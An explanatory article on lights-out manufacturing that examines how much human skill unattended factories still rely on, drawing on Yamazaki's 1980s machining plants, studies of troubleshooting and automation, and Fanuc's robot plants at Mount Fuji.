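# Lights-out factories and how much human skill they still need

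## What it means for a factory to run with nobody present

A lights-out factory, or dark factory, is a plant, or part of one, that produces for a time with no people on the floor. Computer-controlled machines load, process, move and inspect the parts. Since the machines need neither light nor a comfortable temperature, the owner can switch off the lights, heating and air conditioning. An unattended run may last a lunch break, a night, a weekend or several weeks. Whole factories that work this way are rare. More often, a company runs a few cells or machines unattended and staffs the rest. Siemens, which sells factory software, calls this arrangement "lights-sparse".

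TWI, a British engineering research institute, traces lights-out manufacturing to workshops that loaded their machines at the end of the day shift and left them to finish the job. Automatic feeding then let a machine make one part after another. In the 1980s, numerically controlled machine tools, which follow a stored program of cutting movements, raised hopes of entire factories running unattended, but high cost and immature sensors stalled most attempts, as Singh (2026) recounts in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* Cheaper sensors, faster networks and machine learning have revived the ambition. Singh finds that the convincing results come from high-volume work with little variety, such as a machining cell that makes the same part for weeks.

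Whether these plants show how far production can do without people depends on what the people in and around them still do. A plant has resident skill when its own staff can diagnose, repair, reset and improve production without outside help. A factory may run unattended every night and still rely on that skill the next morning.

### Three claims under one name

"Lights-out" can mean that nobody is on the floor for a shift, that the plant employs nobody, or that production needs no human skill anywhere. There is good evidence for the first claim, and people often take it as evidence for the other two.

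At Fabco-Air, a Florida maker of pneumatic valves and actuators, the factory floor is empty at night and on weekends, but the work depends on people who know the machines very well. According to Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023), machinists set up computer-controlled lathes during the day and confirm that they cut good parts. The lathes then run all night and all weekend, drawing metal bar from magazines. The company had worked this way for 18 years, with a team whose average tenure was 25 years. When a machine faults at night, its operator gets an alert by phone and decides whether the lost output justifies driving to the plant.

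A plant with no employees would be a stronger achievement, though an ambiguous one, because its owner could get there by contracting out all maintenance. The skilled workers would then have a different employer and perhaps work in another city. Few manufacturers explicitly defend the third claim. Sandvik's *Six levels of automation in component manufacturing* comes close, since its highest level includes automatic design and predictive maintenance as well as unmanned production. But Sandvik is a vendor describing a goal, and even at that level the absence of human intervention applies only to the factory and its production floor.

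Trade definitions vary between these meanings. Weber (2019), in *Lights-Out Automation*, gives a strict definition in which nobody touches the product at any point in its manufacture, though the plant still stops for routine maintenance and repair. Weber adds that other observers mean only that the plant has no operators. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a lights-out factory as one with nobody permanently stationed on the floor, and states that human work moves to supervision, maintenance and handling exceptions.

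A "fully automated" factory may still need workers. Groover's textbook chapter *Introduction* defines a fully automated machine as one that can run for longer than one work cycle without attention, so a worker may still tend it every tenth or every hundredth cycle. The car-frame plant that A.O. Smith built in Milwaukee in the early 1920s, which Weber calls the first fully automated plant in the world, had 180 operators and could turn out a frame every eight seconds.

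### The work that a factory needs

Six kinds of work keep a factory producing, and an empty floor affects each of them differently.

| Work | What it consists of | What happens to it during an unattended run |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Loading, processing, moving, inspecting and unloading parts | Machines take it over, for as long as material and storage space last |
| Clearing minor stoppages | Freeing a jammed part, wiping a sensor, restarting | Disappears only where the machine recovers by itself; otherwise it waits, and so does production |
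| Changeover | Resetting tools, fixtures and programs for a different product | Waits for the staffed shift, unless the products are similar enough for the machine to switch alone |
| Preventive maintenance | Planned inspection, cleaning, calibration and part replacement | Waits |
| Repair | Finding the cause of a failure and restoring the equipment | Waits, at the cost of lost output |
| Engineering | Designing the product and the process, and improving both | Goes on elsewhere, mostly before the run begins |

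*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a two-armed robot on a working production line for electric motors in South Korea. The robot pushed three flexible cables into holes in each motor's circuit board and soldered them, a step that skilled workers had done by hand. It ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes and made 108 motors, while a person brought motor cores and took away finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes, or roughly every five motors. The cell therefore passes Groover's test for full automation, but it would have run out of work within about a quarter of an hour of being left alone. Fabco-Air's bar magazines and automatic parts collectors solve this problem.

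The robot in the same cell could also deal with some minor stoppages without help. *How is a Minor Stop Defined?*, from leanmanufacturing.online, defines these as stoppages that someone can clear within seconds or minutes by removing or repositioning a workpiece, such as a bottle jammed on a conveyor. When a cable jammed against the circuit board, a force sensor under the motor registered the load, and the robot pulled the cable back a few millimeters and tried again. In two of the 324 insertions, however, the software classified the cable as fully seated when it was not, and the cable later came loose. A worker found both faults during inspection and corrected each in about 47 seconds. With nobody present, the robot would have sent two defective motors down the line.

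Small interventions of this kind kept people in automated plants long after machines had taken over the direct work. Yamafuji (2009), in *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots*, called the remaining support staff "a human island". Visits to seven plants suggested that feeding parts was a major source of trouble on automatic assembly lines. Yamafuji concluded that intelligent robots could replace the support staff, but based this conclusion on simulations and a pilot plant.

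A night shift runs unattended with few stops largely because people have watched the machines closely by day. Clearing a jam takes little skill, but preventing it from recurring takes a good deal. In the procedure set out by leanmanufacturing.online, staff first count the stops and film them, with a high-speed camera if necessary. They then examine the contact surfaces under magnification, restore every setting to its design value, and finally redesign the parts that still cause trouble. Restoring the original condition typically removes 30% to 50% of the stops, leaving at least half for the harder analysis. Suehiro, in *Step 1 Conduct Initial Planning*, holds that workers on the floor can seldom do this alone on modern automated equipment, and that a department or the whole factory has to take part.

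Automation has been most successful at removing changeover work, though within limits. Groover distinguishes programmable machines, which need new tools, fixtures and settings for each batch, from flexible systems, which switch between products with virtually no lost time. Flexible systems can do this because the parts differ only slightly. Engineers are still needed when a product falls outside the range the designers planned for.

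Preventive maintenance and repair are the clearest examples of work that is only postponed. Skipping them for one night does little harm because the day shift can catch up, but an unattended run of several weeks has to fit between two services. Many companies hope to lengthen that interval with digital twins, computer models that use live data from the equipment to forecast wear, though even with a perfect forecast, worn parts would still have to be replaced. Singh reports that most such efforts are still pilot projects, and that many so-called twins only display data, so somebody still has to read the screen and act.

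As for engineering, the soldering cell's run of five hours followed more than a year of development and on-site integration by Kim and colleagues.

### What an automation rate measures

Companies usually support claims about dark factories with an automation rate, meaning the share of process steps or labor that machines perform. Electropedia, the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines the rate in its entry *degree of automation* (2013) as the proportion of a system's functions that are automatic. Under that definition, a rate is valid only if whoever quotes it has specified the system's limits and weighted its functions, but published rates seldom come with those limits or weights.

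The choice of what to count has a large effect on how automated a factory appears. MacDuffie and Pil (1996), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, surveyed car assembly plants around the world and found that each department measured automation differently. Body shops counted the percentage of spot welds that machines made. Paint shops usually counted the activities that machines carried out, which MacDuffie and Pil converted to the share of painted surface. In final assembly, some plants counted automated steps, others the labor saved, and others the fraction of production time that a car spent in automated stations.

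To compare plants, MacDuffie and Pil weighted each department's automation rate by the department's share of labor in the least automated plants: 31% for the body shop, 19% for paint and 50% for assembly. In 1993–94, the 43 plants they had surveyed twice averaged 69% automation in welding, 39% in painting and 2% in assembly, for a labor-weighted total of 29%. For the same factories, a plain average of the three departments would give 37%, and the body shop alone would give 69%.

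The standard measures of automation ignored automated guided vehicles, the driverless carts that carry car bodies between stations, so a plant could scrap its carts without changing its automation rate. But the measures counted unreliable machines in full. MacDuffie and Pil saw plants working overtime, and sometimes a third shift, because some automated equipment had failure rates as high as 30%.

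The more serious problem with using automation rates to judge the need for human skill is that they count only production steps, such as welds, painted surface and assembly tasks. They leave out preventive maintenance, repair and engineering, so a plant could reach 100% and still employ a large repair crew. A plant labelled "fully automated", such as Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing, could therefore have a small staff or a large one. The rates also don't show how long a line can run before it needs somebody.

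### How long a line runs before it stops

How long a line can run with nobody present depends mainly on how often its stations stop and how many of them are in a row. leanmanufacturing.online describes the usual disappointment, in which a line with excellent quality and no breakdowns has one minor stoppage half an hour after the operators leave and then sits idle until they return.

A simple model shows how quickly the problem grows. Suppose that a line has *n* stations in series, so that a stop at any one halts them all, and that each station stops at random, on average once in *m* hours. The chance that one station gets through *T* hours without a stop is exp(−*T*/*m*). If the stations are independent, the chance that all of them do is the product of *n* such terms:

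P(no stop) = exp(−*nT*/*m*)

The quantity *nT*/*m* is the average number of stops on the whole line during the run. If a line has 50 stations that each stop once in 5,000 hours, the line stops once in 100 hours on average. The results below assume nobody is there to restart it.

| Length of run | Average number of stops, *nT*/*m* | Chance of no stop | Average share of the run spent producing |
|---|---|---|---|
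| 8 hours (a night shift) | 0.08 | 92% | 96% |
| 60 hours (a weekend) | 0.6 | 55% | 75% |
| 720 hours (30 days) | 7.2 | 0.07% | 14% |

Equipment that works well for an unattended night shift would almost certainly need help during a month-long run, which is about the length attributed to Fanuc's robot plants in Japan. For a 90% chance of getting through 720 hours unattended, the line can average only 0.105 stops that need a person, because exp(−0.105) is 0.9. That is 1.5% of the 7.2 stops expected in that time, so the machines must clear about 98.5% of stops by themselves, as the soldering robot did when it pulled back a jammed cable. The alternative is to make stops rarer, which would require each station to average about 342,000 hours, or 39 years, between stops.

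The assumed 5,000 hours between stops is generous for high-speed equipment. According to leanmanufacturing.online, a high-speed machine averages 100 to 200 cycles between minor stops before improvement and more than 10,000 after. At ten seconds a cycle, 10,000 cycles take 28 hours, while a station that stops once in 5,000 hours completes 1.8 million cycles between stops.

Real lines can do better or worse than the model predicts. Stops are not fully independent, because a bad batch of parts can halt several stations on the same night, and this clustering leaves more nights without a stop. Wear has the opposite effect, since stops become more frequent the longer the line goes without maintenance. The model also leaves out buffers, the stores of part-finished pieces that let neighboring stations carry on while one is down. A buffer helps when the stopped station recovers by itself within minutes,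 but only delays the halt if the station needs a person. Layout matters most. Twenty lathes that work side by side, each on its own parts, are not in series, so a jam in one reduces the night's output by a twentieth. This is a large part of why machine shops could run unattended long before assembly lines could.

Anyone assessing a plant said to run without people needs to know how long it runs alone, what happens when a fault occurs, who makes repairs, who switches it to a new product, and where those people are. Their location is easy to overlook because the production floor is equally empty whether they are a technician in the next room, an operator at home receiving phone alerts, or a vendor's specialist in another country.

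## Unattended night shifts in machine shops of the 1980s

In October 1981 the Japanese machine-tool builder Yamazaki, which sells under the name Mazak, began production at a plant in Oguchi that ran through the night with nobody on the premises. Hazelhurst (1981), in *Japan builds factory with no workers*, reported that the plant had two shifts of six people, and that four of the twelve were computer technicians. The second shift went home at midnight, and the machines ran for another eight hours. Yamazaki's managers said that a conventional factory would need 250 workers on every shift.

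If something went wrong at night, the computers instructed the robots to correct it. If the robots could not, the computers shut down the line, and it stayed down until people with the skill to fix it returned for the day shift. A stop at one in the morning lost seven hours of production, and no stop could lose more than eight.

Oguchi was a flexible manufacturing system (FMS), a group of computer-controlled machine tools linked by automatic handling so that they can make a mix of parts. *Flexible Manufacturing Systems* (Bessant, 1985), an overview for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, describes two lines, one with eight machining centers and the other with ten. They cut 74 kinds of parts weighing up to 8 tonnes for Yamazaki's own machine tools. Each part traveled on a pallet, a plate that holds it in position while the machine cuts. Four operators loaded the pallets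 by hand, and the line for heavier parts had room to store 16 pallets for the night.

This worked largely because of the size of the parts. The two lines made about 1,400 parts a month, or about 18 parts a shift for 18 machines, assuming 26 working days of three shifts each. The line with the pallet store finished only about eight parts a shift, so if each pallet held one part, the evening crew could leave it two nights' work. Unlike high-speed equipment, Oguchi's machines made only a few long cuts a night, so there was little loading and unloading that could go wrong.

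To keep the machines running, Yamazaki also set cutting speeds below the optimum, so that tools wore more slowly and broke less often. Bessant gives this as part of the reason the plant reached about 95% utilization in 1983.

The labor savings are harder to determine. Yamazaki's figure of 250 workers a shift implies 500 over two shifts, whereas Bessant compares the 12 people at Oguchi with 215 operators for conventional machining. The figure of 12 also excludes most of the support staff. Bessant cites an observer named Driscoll, who found that perhaps ten times as many people, or about 60, supported the six direct operators by clearing away metal chips, loading and unloading, writing programs and doing other office work. A conventional shop has support staff too, so the true saving is less than advertised, but neither account gives enough detail to calculate it.

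### The same night shift in Kentucky and Minokamo

Yamazaki used its experience at Oguchi to design more plants, including one in Florence, Kentucky. In 1985 nobody was in that plant from midnight to 8 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Employees Exit but Work Goes On*. A company vice president said that if the machines could not correct a problem automatically, they shut down for the night.

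Bessant describes Florence differently, with 15 workers on the day shifts and four control personnel supervising the "unmanned" night shift. The four may have sat in a control room away from the machines, or the arrangement may have changed between the two accounts. The difference matters because four people on site could restart a line that would otherwise stand idle until morning.

The Florence plant still needed people for intricate jobs that machines could not do. Mazak and Batesville Casket, a Kentucky coffin maker with a robotic assembly line, told the newspaper that technicians were in great demand. Bessant describes a wider shortage of maintenance staff and, above all, of engineers who knew production, software and the particular plant, and counts it among the main limits on the spread of flexible manufacturing systems.

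At Yamazaki's larger plant in Minokamo, about 60 machine tools and 30 robots worked without people on the third shift and all day on Sundays, according to Kemelhor's *Manufacturing Automation in Japan*, an American engineer's report of a study tour in February 1986. One operator staffed the computer room on each of the other two shifts. The plant still employed about 300 people, including 60 engineers. Many of the others presumably assembled and finished products, because the automated lines made only parts and the plant produced 250 complete machine tools a month.

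| Yamazaki plant | People on the staffed shifts | Night shift | Wider workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oguchi, 1981 | Six on each of two shifts (Hazelhurst) | Nobody | Perhaps 60 in support (Bessant, citing Driscoll) |
| Florence, Kentucky, about 1985 | 15 on the day shifts (Bessant) | Nobody (Los Angeles Times), or four control personnel (Bessant) | Not stated |
| Minokamo, 1986 | One in the computer room per shift, very few on the floor (Kemelhor) | Nobody, and nobody on Sundays | About 300 employees, including 60 engineers (Kemelhor) |

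Kemelhor gives downtime at Minokamo as less than 3%. That is remarkably low for a plant of this size, but the figure probably came from the hosts at Yamazaki, who had a commercial interest in it. The company was selling factories as well as machine tools, and in 1981 its managing director was offering foreign industrialists an unmanned plant for about $20 million.

### Japanese and American systems compared

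Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School studied 35 flexible manufacturing systems in the United States and 60 in Japan for *Postindustrial Manufacturing*, a 1986 article in the Harvard Business Review. Eighteen of the Japanese systems ran untended at night and none of the American ones did, although the two groups used similar machines in similar numbers. The Japanese systems also made more kinds of parts, with an average of 93 compared with 10, and achieved 84% utilization compared with 52%.

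Jaikumar attributed the gap to the people in charge of the systems. In Japan, a small team of engineers designed and installed a system, then stayed on the shop floor to run it, rewriting programs and removing causes of failure until it could run unattended. American companies tended to break up the project team once the system worked, and the operators who inherited it avoided changing anything. Engineers made up more than 40% of the workforce at the Japanese companies in the study and 8% at the American ones. On this account, a system could run unattended at night only after resident engineers had worked on it for months.

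Seiko's clock factory at Ishioka, another stop on Kemelhor's tour, fits the explanation well. Its automatic lathes ran around the clock, seven days a week, with a few people to change tools occasionally and watch over the machines. The plant had designed and built those lathes itself. Its 60 engineers and technicians designed the clocks and both designed and maintained the production machinery.

A survey that Bessant cites supports Jaikumar's finding on night work. It found unmanned night shifts at 14 of 29 Japanese systems for box-shaped parts, such as gearbox housings, but at only one of nine for round parts, such as shafts, which are harder for automatic equipment to handle. That is 39% of all the systems, compared with 30% in Jaikumar's sample. Bessant warns, however, that "unmanned" usually meant a plant could run alone for short periods if necessary. By then, most companies had given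 up on fully unmanned production and wanted minimum staffing, with the option of an unattended night. One reason was that sensors could not yet detect tool wear reliably, so designers deliberately kept a role for skilled operators.

In the US National Bureau of Standards report *A Survey of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Implementations*, Darrow (1986) collected descriptions of 258 systems from published articles, without visiting plants or questioning their owners. The regional analysis covers 253 of them: 107 in Western Europe, 64 in the United States, 59 in Japan and 23 in Eastern Europe. The totals depend heavily on definitions and sources. Ayres (1987), in *Future Trends in Factory Automation*, cites a United Nations count from about the same time that puts Japan ahead of the United States, with 100 systems to 46.

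Darrow's literature survey very probably lists the same two Yamazaki lines twice. Two records describe lines of eight and ten machines at Oguchi, and two more describe lines of eight and ten machines in "Aichi", the prefecture that contains Oguchi. The Aichi records give the number of parts as 74, which is Bessant's total for the two Oguchi lines. One pair of records gives crews of two and four, and the other gives two crews of three, so both add up to the six people per shift that Yamazaki reported in 1981.

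Darrow seems to contradict Jaikumar on flexibility. American and Japanese systems both tended to work in small lots, which Darrow takes as a sign of flexibility in both countries. But Jaikumar judges flexibility by the variety of parts, which is separate from lot size. A system that makes the same ten parts all year, five at a time, would look flexible to Darrow and rigid to Jaikumar.

Differences in products may also help explain the gap. In Darrow's data, weighted by the number of machines and excluding systems with unknown products, 61% of Japanese flexible manufacturing made parts for machine tools, compared with 7% in the United States, where military and heavy equipment were more important. A machine-tool builder needs many kinds of parts in small numbers, which may account for some of the difference in variety. A builder that installs its own system also employs the system's designers.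 Darrow lists Yamazaki as both supplier and user at its Japanese plants, and much the same was true of Fanuc, which made machine controls and was running its own unmanned machining in these years. The engineers Jaikumar described, who stayed with the system, were therefore easiest to find in companies that built such systems, and a buyer in another industry would have had to hire or train them.

Factories outside Japan also ran unattended shifts. Darrow's records include a cell at the Swedish electrical company ASEA that made 18 kinds of motor parts with one staffed shift and two unmanned ones, and a Czechoslovak machine-tool plant that ran 24 hours a day with one staffed shift. At Toshiba Tungaloy, a Japanese maker of cutting tools, a system with an unmanned night shift handled 3,600 kinds of parts in lots that averaged five. It employed 16 workers, compared with 70 under the previous arrangement.

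### Finding the fault

The morning crew at such a plant sometimes found that a line had been stopped for hours. How much longer it stayed down depended on how quickly somebody could find the cause. Susan Bereiter and Steven Miller of Carnegie Mellon University studied this troubleshooting in the American car industry, where computers controlled large groups of machines.

*Investigating Downtime and Trouble-Shooting in Computer-Controlled Production Systems* (Bereiter and Miller, 1987) begins with failure records from one computer-controlled production process. Downtime was a serious problem there, and much of it came from difficulty in maintaining the equipment. Plant staff blamed the failures that they had to trace through the computerized process controllers, and the failure records supported this view. The automation had added a layer of program logic between a symptom, such as a stopped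 conveyor, and its physical cause.

For *A Field-Based Study of Trouble-Shooting in Computer-Controlled Manufacturing Systems*, Bereiter and Miller (1989) watched maintenance specialists work on real faults and questioned them immediately afterwards. For each step, they recorded which source of information the specialist consulted, what the specialist believed about the fault, what action followed and why. The specialists drew on many sources, and the controllers' displays were only one of those they used often. Someone who could see only those displays, from a control room or another city, would have had only part of the evidence.

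*Difficulties in Troubleshooting Automated Manufacturing Systems* (Bereiter and Miller, 1990) reports that even experts found several stages of troubleshooting difficult, including gathering background information, thinking of possible causes, testing them and attempting repairs. A maintainer therefore had to know how the particular system normally behaved and what had happened before it stopped, as well as how to replace a part. Bereiter and Miller recommended changes to plant management and controller design, which suggests they thought some of the difficulty was avoidable.

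A small fault could cause a long stop. At Mitsubishi's car plant in Normal, Illinois, metal shavings on a proximity switch, a sensor that detects a nearby part, could halt the entire production line. A manager there estimates in *Maintaining the Auto-Industry's Automated Edge* that diagnosis usually takes up 90% of the downtime.

Measurements from a German aircraft plant give diagnosis a smaller share. Bessant reports a study of the flexible manufacturing system at Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm in Augsburg, which followed 24 machines on three shifts for 6,000 hours. Maintenance and repair accounted for 56% of the downtime, and the study divided that portion as follows:

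| Stage | Share of maintenance and repair downtime |
|---|---|
| Waiting for someone to respond | 22% |
| Diagnosis | 20% |
| Getting replacement parts | 9% |
| Repair or overhaul | 40% |
| Restarting production | 9% |

Response and diagnosis together took 42%, slightly more than the repair itself. Those figures come from a plant with all three shifts working. On an unattended night, the response stage lasts until morning unless the system can call somebody. Ayres expected future systems to call maintenance automatically whenever a cell shut down. This would shorten the wait, but the person who answered would still have to find the fault.

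The Augsburg researchers concluded that more complex and automated systems needed more highly skilled maintenance specialists. They also found that the fewer people a plant had, the more broadly educated each had to be. A factory that cut its workforce sharply could thus depend more on the skill of those who remained.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had offered a general explanation for this pattern several years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers of automatic systems often see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. But the designers' own errors can become a major source of trouble, and the operator still has to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. These remaining tasks may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about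 how to support. Automating the easy parts of the job can also make the difficult parts harder.

The second half of the argument is that operators lose skills they do not use. Bainbridge drew on studies of process plants, where an experienced operator brings the output to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may therefore perform like a beginner when it fails and they have to take over. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring a process to controlling it.

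The factory evidence partly supports the idea that automation leaves people only the hardest work. Miller and Bereiter (1986), in *A Comparison of a Manual and Computer-integrated Production Process*, counted the decisions involved in assembling and welding a car body. People made nearly 75% of them in a mainly manual system and fewer than 10% in an automated one. People still had to diagnose faults, which even expert maintainers found difficult. But much of the work left to people at Oguchi was easy. They clamped castings to pallets and cleared away metal chips because machines handled irregular objects badly. Bainbridge's phrase "arbitrary collection of tasks" describes these jobs better.

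The need for a person to take over suddenly is central to Bainbridge's argument, but it hardly arises in a machine shop. A machine tool can stop in the middle of a cut and wait, whereas a pilot whose autopilot fails has to fly the aircraft at once. Yamazaki's computers shut down the line when something went wrong, so a failure caused a delay rather than an emergency. Diagnosis was harder in one respect, because nobody had seen or heard the machine fail, and Bereiter and Miller's experts struggled to get that kind of background information.

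None of these studies measured whether skills faded. Staffing at the time made that less likely, because every plant with an unattended night shift also had at least one staffed shift, when people could handle the machines and deal with faults. The Japanese engineers in Jaikumar's study got even more practice because they kept changing the programs and adding new parts. The risk would be greater in a plant where serious faults were rare and nobody had reason to change the system.

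Minokamo was reliable, with reported downtime of under 3%, but its employees were still learning their skills in the automated plant itself, alongside 60 engineers, and the company was still designing its next plant. The employees' average age was 26, so most could have had only a few years' experience of manual machining to forget.

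## Fanuc's robot plants at the foot of Mount Fuji

Fanuc, a Japanese company that makes machine-tool controls, industrial robots and small machine tools, is the standard example of a lights-out manufacturer. Its headquarters in Oshino, at the foot of Mount Fuji, includes plants for casting, pressing, machining, painting and assembly, spread over 1.78 million square meters of forest. According to the usual account, Fanuc has operated lights-out since 2001, its robots build about 50 robots a day, and production can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. By comparison, Yamazaki's plants ran alone for a night or a Sunday at a time.

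### Where the 30-day claim comes from

The figures go back at least to *Fade to Black*, a June 2003 article by Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield in the American magazine Business 2.0. In it, Gary Zywiol, a Fanuc vice president, said that the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights. Design World, which repeats the quotation, identifies Zywiol as a vice president of Fanuc Robotics America, so the best-known description of the plants came from an executive at an overseas subsidiary.

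Fanuc's own chronology has a different date for the 30-day run. The company lists a new sheet metal factory for 2000 and a new factory for injection-molding machines for 2001. It first lists the robot cells that made 720 hours (30 days) of continuous unmanned operation possible in 2002, as "put to practical use" that year.

Those cells machined parts. At a Chicago trade show in 2006, Fanuc's American subsidiary displayed three robots and a laser vision sensor tending a machining operation. Fanuc Robotics (2006) described the display as a miniature version of a system in use at the parent company that could run unmanned for 720 hours. The usual account therefore seems to combine cells that could machine metal parts unattended for a month with separate lines that assembled about 50 robots a day. Fanuc's recent company profiles likewise mention long unmanned operation, including nights and weekends,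 in connection with machining.

Assembly may still have run unattended for shorter periods. Jerry Perez, a manager at Fanuc's American subsidiary, told Machine Design that the lights-out techniques the company announced in 2001 covered robots, motors, controllers and circuit boards. He did not say how long each line could run unattended.

Both descriptions of the 720-hour cells refer to what the cells could do, and neither records a run that lasted the full month. Mazak later installed a turning cell loaded by a Fanuc robot, with a target of 720 unmanned hours, but one operator on each of two shifts still looked after both that cell and a manually loaded machine.

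The production rate is also long out of date. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from the trade association AMT, still gave it as 50 robots a day. By June 2024, according to Fanuc's company profile (2024), the headquarters plant could make 7,400 robots a month and the plant at Tsukuba, northeast of Tokyo, another 8,000, or about 500 a day in total. Actual output has been lower. Fanuc's cumulative total rose from 500,000 robots in 2017 to a million in 2023, an average of somewhat more than 200 a day.

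### How a machining cell runs for weeks

Fanuc lengthened its unattended runs in stages. It began unmanned machining at night in 1980, at its new Fuji factory. *The practical approach to an unmanned FMS operation* describes the basic unit as an industrial robot combined with a computer-controlled machine tool. By 1993 the company had reached 72 hours. *Introduction to FANUC CELL 60 and its application* (Lee, Ono and Lee, 1993) presented the 72-hour system and showed how to extend an existing flexible manufacturing system to run for the same time. The 720-hour cells made the run ten times as long, which also increased the expected number of stops tenfold.

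In Fanuc's plants for motor parts, an automated warehouse supplies workpieces to the machining cells. Kusuda (2008) says in *Direct input and output system* that most accounts of the unmanned factory concentrate on the robots and overlook the supply of material. Tetsuro Mori of Seibu Electric, a Japanese equipment maker, developed the material-handling system that Kusuda describes, and Fanuc applied the concept throughout its production facilities. Kusuda relied on an interview with Mori, who had reason to stress the invention's importance, but the point is sound because even a perfectly reliable robot stops when it has nothing to load. At Oguchi, the machines could work at night only on what four operators had clamped to pallets before they went home.

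The next step is to load each workpiece into the machine without an operator. Fanuc's newest large machining plant opened at Tsukuba in September 2018. It makes robot components and, at about 40,000 square meters, is the company's largest. According to Fanuc's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*, robots pick up castings and other raw pieces lying in random positions in a bin. The robots use an electromagnet or a vacuum gripper, depending on the material, and change fingers to suit the shape. Driverless carts connect receiving, machining, finishing and inspection.

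The plant has 13 machining cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. In each cell, a vision sensor finds the workpiece, and a robot adjusts its grip to the workpiece's size and places it in the fixture that holds it for cutting. After machining, a large robot holds the part while a small one removes the sharp edges. Because the large robot can turn the part in any direction, workers no longer have to clamp it in a fixture for this step.

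Fanuc monitors the machine tools and robots in its machining plants for changes in accuracy, so that engineers can correct a small error before it spoils a month's output. At Tsukuba, robots or other automatic equipment also feed finished pieces to a coordinate measuring machine, which checks their dimensions by touching or scanning points on the surface.

Fanuc says that preventing minor stoppages is the key to running the plant. In its example, when a vision sensor fails to detect a workpiece, the system repeats the step and production continues. Retrying works for passing faults, such as a reflection or an awkwardly placed casting, which cause most minor stoppages. It doesn't help if the lens is dirty or the gripper is broken. The 13 cells work in parallel, so if one needs a person, the other 12 can keep running.

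Fanuc acknowledges that visual inspection and screw inspection at Tsukuba are still hard to automate. Its description does not cover how the cells deal with worn cutting tools or metal chips, both of which limited unattended work at Yamazaki's plants.

Sensors at Tsukuba track temperature and humidity, partly to prevent heatstroke, so people evidently spend enough time in the building for its climate to matter. Fanuc's machining plants also monitor light levels. The trade magazine Industrial Automation India, by contrast, says Fanuc's factories need no lighting or climate control for people.

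### Four versions of the Sheet Metal Factory

The clearest record of how Fanuc reduced the need for people is from a less famous plant that makes the steel cabinets for robot controllers. Fanuc's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes making these cabinets as the company's first attempt at full automation. Robots cut, bend, weld and paint the metal, work that most cabinet makers only partly automate. Fanuc built the plant in 2000 and has since developed three more versions of it.

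| Version | Trouble that Fanuc identified | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Building 1, 2000 | Inefficient handling of parts; frequent enough minor stoppages to need reducing | First fully automated cutting, bending, welding and painting |
| Building 2, 2011 | Machines waiting for parts; unreliable handling; damage to robot cables | New layout with stores and buffers; robots with built-in vision; a redesigned robot arm; better welding guns |
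| Building 3, 2016 | Defects arising inside the equipment | Automatic checks of bending angles and welds; more compact machines; 25% more capacity |
| Building 1 renewed, 2022 | Bottlenecks; cable trouble in accessories; manual die cleaning | More cutting machines and fewer separate welding steps; wireless accessories; automatic die cleaning; 40% more capacity than Building 3 |

The first building was automated, but its layout made it hard to move parts between machines, and minor stoppages were a problem. It took Fanuc 11 years to open a building designed around those lessons. The engineers added buffers between machines and gave the robots cameras so that a slightly misplaced part caused less trouble.

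Cable problems were a factor in both the 2011 and 2022 redesigns. A robot's cables bend every time the arm moves, and Fanuc reports that a different arm design in 2011 greatly reduced cable faults. In 2022 it switched to wireless accessories to avoid cable problems elsewhere in the equipment. Repairing a broken cable would have restored production each time, but removing the cause required a redesign.

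Fanuc automated die cleaning in the 2022 version. Dies are the shaped tools that form the metal, and dirt on them can mark or distort the sheet. Cleaning them is preventive maintenance, which people usually do, and it is the only maintenance task in the plant that Fanuc specifically reports automating. People presumably still replace worn dies and service the cleaning devices.

Fanuc's stated aim for the renewed building was "operating compact equipment for long hours with minimal staff". The company was still planning for some staff after 22 years of work on a single type of product in a plant full of its own robots. It also drew on its engineers' experience of what had gone wrong over those years.

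### Who works in the factories

Visitors to Oshino see very few workers. In April 2014, Fanuc had more than 2,700 robots in 20 factories there. *More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes a busload of visitors at an open house that month who all turned away from the robots to look at the only person on the floor, a man far down a row of machines. He was carrying what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment, and Anderson guessed that he was doing preventive maintenance.

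By 2021 Fanuc had more than 4,000 robots in its own factories. Shinichi Tanzawa, who ran its European business, said in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021) that only a handful of people worked in some of the plants. Most of the people in the factories were engineers behind the scenes, who received an alarm by phone when something went wrong and could respond quickly. Responding quickly to faults that automatic recovery cannot fix depends on having those engineers nearby or at least on call.

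The amount of manual work varies widely between products. The table below shows each product's total monthly capacity across all the plants that make it, as Fanuc reported in 2024. A servo motor turns to a precisely controlled position, and a servo amplifier supplies its power. A collaborative robot can work beside people without a safety fence.

| Product | Monthly capacity | Who or what does the assembly |
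|---|---|---|
| Servo motors | 220,000 | Highly automated, from picking out the parts to packing |
| Servo amplifiers | 110,000 | Robots, for every step up to testing |
| Controls for machine tools and robots | 39,000 | Many robots, including for complex steps that once needed people |
| Robots | 15,400 | Automated systems with large numbers of robots |
| Robodrill machining centers | 2,500 | Robots for units such as tool changers; workers and collaborative robots for spindles |
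| Roboshot injection-molding machines | 600 | Workers and collaborative robots together, for heavy units |
| Robocut wire-cutting machines | 150 | Workers and collaborative robots together, for heavy units |

Fanuc reports assembly shared between people and robots only for the three products it makes in the smallest numbers here. Cost probably explains much of this. Engineers may need months to automate an assembly step, and that effort is easier to justify for 220,000 motors a month than for 150 wire-cutting machines. Weight and difficulty matter too, since a spindle has to turn very accurately and the heavy units are awkward to handle. Fanuc's *Introduction of Factories* still describes people and collaborative robots assembling these machines together. At the Roboshot plant, collaborative robots now also wash parts and apply anti-rust oil, according to Fanuc (2025).

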